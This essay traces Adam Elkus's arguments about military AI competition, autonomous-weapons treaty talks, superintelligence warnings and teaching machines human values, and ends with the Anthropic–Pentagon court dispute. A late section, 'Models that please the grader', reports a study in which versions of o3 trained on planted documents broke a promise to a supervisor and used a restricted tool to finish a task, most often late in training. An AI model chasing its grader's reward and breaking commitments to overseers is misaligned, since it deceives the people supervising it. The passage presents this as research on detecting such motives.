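A short lead might still decide a war, and some analysts thought AI could decide one. Elkus's *Slate* essay *The A.I. Wars?* (2015) begins with Alan Turing and the codebreakers who helped win the Battle of the Atlantic, then turns to people who thought Turing's ideas about AI could be just as important. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned of a "robotics gap", like the Cold War "missile gap". Scharre had compared swarms of robots to precision-guided weapons. Elkus discloses having consulted on one of Scharre's reports.

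The comparison with the missile gap shows both that a state can be wrong about a rival's lead and that it can race anyway. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was. The belief still helped to drive American missile building.

Scharre thought the United States led in military robots, but that its lead was fragile because commercial robotics was spreading and only 5 percent of the Pentagon's research and procurement money went to unmanned systems. He expected the winner to be whoever worked out the best ways of using robots, even if somebody else built them first. By that standard, a gap in the models themselves is a poor measure of who is winning.

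In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz later examined how long such a lead could last. He treats AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. If armies use much the same software as companies, advances will spread quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If military AI needs specialized work, the leader can stay ahead for longer. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that reaching a capability first costs an extra $30 billion and is worth $5 billion a month until the rival catches up. The effort pays off only if the lead lasts more than six months, which is about the length of the gap now in question.

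Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that AI research had been tied to defence from the start, so a ban on autonomous weapons could not prevent military competition, and people should try to manage that competition instead. He added that some of the riskiest military uses of AI involve systems that do not select and attack their own targets. Elkus's robot general would be an example of such a system.

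Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw two barely controlled races as of June 2026, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and little sign of an arms control agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone builds a machine with general human-level ability.

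The comparison with nuclear arms can also mislead, as Scharre and the interviewer Anja Kaspersen warned on a Carnegie Council podcast. Inspectors can count missiles, but armies may use the same AI model to schedule supplies and to pick targets. Armies may race for speed. A military analyst whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed said that people couldn't organise themselves to play football with 100 players a side and 50 balls, but a swarm of robots could coordinate perfectly. The analyst also described a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to respond. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot would then lose to one that doesn't, so both sides would have a reason to remove the person.

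### Whether to ban autonomous weapons

Campaigners want a treaty to stop armies before they reach that point. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for a ban on weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks." The group argues that such weapons would struggle to tell civilians from soldiers or to judge whether an attack's military value justifies the harm to civilians. It adds that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that no person had chosen to commit, and that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that more than 1,000 AI professionals, roboticists and others had released an open letter that July calling for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind.

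Opponents replied that machines might do less harm than soldiers. CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) points out that machines don't suffer from fatigue or combat stress. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* argues that states have a moral duty to fight as sparingly as they can, and that banning research before anyone knows what it might offer would be wrong, though it accepts that autonomous weapons may need special regulation. The argument about fighting sparingly depends on armies using autonomous weapons' greater precision to spare civilians. They could also use it to attack more targets, and the faster strikes in Iran show that armies value speed too.

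The other common objection concerns what rivals are likely to do. The robot entrepreneur Sankaet Pathak told Duncan that Americans could not refuse to arm robots and assume others would do the same, because China and Russia do not share that view. A treaty is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if states can check that others are complying. That may be hard, because a drone that needs a human's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a few lines of code.

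Elkus took no side on a ban in either War on the Rocks essay. In the 2014 essay, Elkus sets aside "the much-debated issue of a robot that makes a kill decision" to ask whether users understand their machines. The 2015 essay notes that growing opposition to machine decision-making in war creates legal, ethical and public relations barriers for the Pentagon, but does not say whether the opponents are right. Whether users understand their machines does matter to anyone drafting a treaty. If the treaty requires only that a human approve each attack, an officer with seven minutes and no idea how the program chose the target would satisfy it. Campaigners include the word "meaningful" in their formula to exclude such cases, but diplomats would have to agree on how much time and understanding it requires.

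Diplomats have not got that far. They have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In October 2026 it looked as though negotiations might begin. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

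In *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, Travers (2026) asked whether the November conference in Geneva would be another missed opportunity. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted its first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

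However, the convention works by consensus, so all 128 parties have to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the talks collapsed just before 5am on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The conference instead asked states to work out, again by consensus, an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations."

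Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they agreed treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without waiting for everyone to join. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a treaty banning autonomous weapons, if reached the same way, would probably not bind the armies best able to build them.

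## Warnings about superintelligence and the teaching of human values

Musk, who was afraid of an AI that nobody could control, spoke of "summoning the demon". Elkus's reply, part of which a blog reposted as *don't fear artificial intelligence?*, mainly discusses how such talk affects people who use computers every day.

Elkus observes that many people already feel helpless in front of their machines. For them, computing is at best a chore and at worst so confusing that a specialist has to step in. Elkus concedes that alarm about AI did not create this helplessness but thinks it worsens it, because people who hear a famous engineer talk about demons learn to fear machines instead of learning how they work. That widens the gap between those who build self-driving cars and those who will ride in them. The riders then lose some of their autonomy, which Elkus defines as understanding everyday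 technology at some level and making confident decisions about how to use it.

Elkus's argument identifies a possible harm from alarming people, whether or not Musk was right about the danger. A warning can frighten people into passivity or prompt them to learn regardless of whether it is true. If the danger is real, a warning that leads to precautions may be worth some lost confidence among computer users. To show that Musk was wrong to raise the alarm, Elkus would also need to show that the danger is small, or that plainer words would have worked as well.

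Musk did speak more plainly when he called for regulation, which he does just before he mentions the demon in the transcript printed by The Daily Dot. Elkus agreed with him that AI can't be left purely to programmers, so they were closer on policy than the essay implies when it compares Musk to a village elder in a horror film. Regulation also gives people some control over what companies build, which Elkus's definition of autonomy omits. A passenger who understands her self-driving car can decide when to take the wheel, but understanding it gives her no say in the manufacturer's next car.

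Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014, after Elkus's essay had appeared, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes this warning. Readers sometimes group it with Musk's, but Hawking did not use Musk's demon metaphor.

### What warnings do to the public

Hoes and Gilardi have since tested some effects of such warnings in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point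 on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people thought more likely than catastrophe throughout.

Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Elkus's complaint was different, since someone can worry about both extinction and present harms and still feel less able to cope with her own computer. The experiments also left out the factor that Elkus blamed, because the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the results.

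*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer, because its participants read briefings that described AI in human terms to different degrees. But the questions concerned blame for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. A direct test of Elkus's first step would give one group Musk's metaphor and another group the same warning in plain words, then measure which group was more willing to learn how a program works.

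Research by people who want the public to act on AI risk gives Elkus some indirect support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They add that films such as *The Terminator* make audiences think of an AI takeover as fiction, which is similar to Elkus's complaint about Skynet, the murderous computer in those films.

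Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger is real, and these explanations do not imply helplessness. They also acknowledge that fear sometimes works, as when *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy. They attribute the difference to the audience's knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War.

### Learning values by watching people

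The argument in Bostrom's book does not depend on Musk's language about demons, so criticizing that language does not answer it. Stuart Russell summarized the argument in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. If a machine that has improved itself far beyond human intelligence has a slightly wrong goal, it will pursue that goal extremely well. In Bostrom's example, people tell such a machine to make paperclips and it turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them.

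Russell's answer was to have machines learn what people want by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns to raise the score it receives for its actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what score that behaviour would maximise. A household robot might see its owner get up, grind some "brown round things" in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and then look happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. Russell thought machines could also learn from books, films and the web, which record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

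Elkus attacked this plan in April 2016. One of the two main arguments comes from Harry Collins, a British sociologist who studies knowledge that people have but struggle to put into words. Machines get such knowledge from the society around them. Elkus gives the example of a robot that cares for old people in Japan, which behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus therefore finds talk of machines learning human values "frustratingly circular", since a machine needs to know a good deal about a society before it can make sense of what people there do.

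Elkus's essay opens with a robot that should give way to pedestrians. Such a robot would have difficulty learning why people give way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it sees a man step aside in a corridor, which he does with probability 0.9 if he is courteous and 0.6 if he merely wants to avoid a collision. If the robot initially thought the two motives equally likely, the sighting multiplies the odds of courtesy by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability to only 60%. After three such sightings of the same man, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability is 77%. The probability passes 95% only after eight sightings.

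The robot would learn more from a better-chosen observation. Suppose the man would hold a door for someone well behind him with probability 0.8 if he is courteous and 0.1 if he only cares about avoiding collisions. If the robot again starts from even odds and sees him hold the door, the probability that he is courteous rises to 89%.

Collins's point applies to where the robot gets these numbers. In a busy hospital, good manners might mean moving on quickly, and the 0.9 and 0.6 might be reversed. The same step aside would then lower the probability of courtesy to 40%. The robot can't interpret what it sees until it knows how polite people behave in that building.

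The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related objection in December 2022. In a column quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, she wrote that notions such as kindness were "much more complex and context-dependent" than anything inverse reinforcement learning had mastered. ChatGPT had come out two weeks earlier. Language models have since weakened the objection considerably, because they learned a great deal from text about how people behave, without programmers having to write rules for it.

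In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined which values Anthropic's Claude expresses in practice. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement. A Claude model then labelled the values in each answer, and human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. The model identified 3,307 values, many of which depended on the situation. For example, Claude tended to stress "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

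So a machine can learn social knowledge that nobody can fully state. Collins was right about where such knowledge comes from, since the models learned it from human writing, but that is no reason to think machines can't learn it. *Slate*'s headline, "Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence", was too strong.

### Whose values?

Elkus's other argument, that people disagree about which values to teach a machine, has aged better. Elkus cites the psychologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues, who showed that experiments on people in rich Western countries are a poor guide to people elsewhere. Americans also disagree with one another, and Elkus doubts that supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders would agree on what to teach a machine. If a machine learned about race from films, those films might include *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Elkus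 thinks the harder problem is deciding "which humans ought to have the social, political, and economic power" to make AI obey their values.

The Claude study suggests who has that power now. The five values that Huang and colleagues found most often were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. The researchers note that the wider list fits the "helpful, honest, and harmless" standard that guides Claude's training. Claude strongly resisted what users wanted in only 3% of the conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. When a user's values conflicted with the company's rules, Claude usually followed the rules.

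In 2015 Russell told Quanta Magazine that there would be a "values industry" with a huge incentive to get things right, because nobody would buy a robot from a company whose robots had cooked the family cat. That gives buyers some power over a robot's values, but it gives none to other people the robot might harm, such as a pedestrian whose foot it rolls over.

Elkus also objected that Russell's talk of "tradeoffs" and "value functions" assumes that a machine should be a utilitarian and judge actions by the total welfare they produce. That doesn't follow, because a value function only ranks outcomes. Its designers could make it rank every outcome with a broken promise below every outcome without one, which no utilitarian would accept.

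### The replies to Elkus

Both replies appeared on the site of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had published the 2015 open letter Russell drafted, so neither was neutral. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, accused Elkus of taking snippets of one interview out of context and inventing a position for Russell. She pointed out that Russell had told an audience at CERN that January that "values differ across individuals and cultures", and that he wanted the whole human race involved in the learning. Elkus had advised Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, to brush up on the history of AI.

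The charge about context is fair. Elkus quotes Russell as saying that "machines should err on the side of doing nothing" where values conflict, and presents this as Russell's reassuring answer to cultural differences. In the interview, Russell first calls such differences "an intrinsic problem", then introduces the idea with "You could say" and immediately adds, "That might be difficult." Elkus left out all three remarks, which made an option Russell doubted look like his recommendation.

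Conn was less careful elsewhere. She took Elkus to mean that a white Western man has no right to work on the problem, when Elkus had asked what gives such scientists the right to *determine* a machine's values. She replied to his point about *The Birth of a Nation* that an AI could watch every film and read all the reviews, and learn how opinion changed over time. But the film was a great commercial success in 1915, so somebody has to decide how much weight a machine should give the audiences who bought tickets and the critics who later condemned it.

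The other reply, the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, came from Matt Scherer, who wrote the blog *Law and AI*. He too accused Elkus of attacking a straw man, but agreed that the people who discuss AI safety are not representative of humanity. He noted that many religious people and firm individualists reject utilitarianism, and that they were largely absent from the conferences. Scherer also argued that a machine would have to understand human values and, separately, "care" about them. Russell had spent more time on how to make machines care, and Scherer thought Elkus had mistaken this for neglect of how to make them understand.

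### Russell's later answer

Russell returned to the subject in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage in which Russell quotes Elkus, as "one critic", asking by what right "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" like Russell should decide. Russell replies that he never meant to install a moral code and that by "values" he means preferences, down to which pizza someone wants. He proposes that machines learn to predict each person's preferences separately while remaining uncertain about them.

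The uncertainty is meant to keep machines under control. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell writes that a machine unsure of its true objective will be more "deferential". For example, a household robot might be 70% sure that its owner wants some old papers thrown away. If throwing them away gains 10 points when she does and loses 20 when she doesn't, acting at once gains 7 − 6 = 1 point on average. Asking first loses 1 point for bothering her but avoids the mistake, so it gains 7 − 1 = 6 points on average. With these numbers, the robot does better to ask whenever it thinks the chance of being wrong is above 5%, so a robot that is certain never asks.

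This is a good reply to anyone who thought Russell wanted to write his own morals into machines. It deals less well with conflicts between people. If the papers belong to the owner's husband, for example, the robot still needs a way to determine whose answer to follow.

Russell told Gardels that an AI could respect different cultures by maximising the sum of everyone's utilities, because an action that affected only Chinese people would then follow Chinese preferences. But adding up utilities is only one way to settle a conflict, and a majority vote can give a different result. Suppose closing a street to cars would give 60 residents 1 point each and take 2 points from each of 40 others. The sum is 60 − 80 = −20, so the machine would keep the street open to cars, while a majority would vote to close it. Russell accepts that whoever decides such a case has to make a tradeoff. He lists an AI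 system, the UN, Microsoft and God as possible deciders, and Elkus would want to know which of them it will be.

### Models that please the grader

Scherer's distinction between understanding values and caring about them has become important for a reason that Elkus did not raise. Developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt at a task. They hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned. People trying to work out a model's motives therefore face the same problem as the robot in the corridor, which had trouble telling courtesy from collision avoidance.

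Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this by making the two motives lead to opposite behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

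The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they report how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
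| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it had read about the grader. It sometimes noted the conflict in its written reasoning and still broke the promise, so ignorance of what OpenAI's leaders were supposed to want can't explain its failure.

The experiment used planted beliefs and a narrow set of tasks, and it did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released. But the result makes it harder to interpret good behaviour in other models. The values Claude displayed in 308,210 conversations could be ones it holds, or ones it has learned that its graders like to see. Elkus worried that machines would not understand human values or would serve the values of a few, whereas Højmark and colleagues found a model that could apparently identify what its makers wanted but did something else.

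### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Elkus's question about power reached the courts in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows it through the appeal judges' opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

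Officials said they feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. They cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". On 25 September two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon. They held that the company's motives were legally irrelevant, though they did not doubt its "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

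The judges thus treated a developer's ability to train a model as power over the customers who depend on it. Elkus had written that "no amount of data-driven algorithms" would settle who should have such power. A better algorithm would not have settled this dispute, because both sides knew what the contract prohibited but disagreed about who was entitled to prohibit it. Conn had written in 2016 that governments, policymakers and a robot's owners would all help decide its values, but she did not say what should happen when they disagree.

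Both sides have a case. Unlike Anthropic's managers, the Pentagon answers to someone the public elected, the president. But the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument in October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Americans whom the Pentagon might watch had no part in negotiating the contract.

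The ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August a federal court in California had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law.

In a February statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy. He called on lawmakers to write the limits into law, rather than let the company or the Pentagon have the final say.
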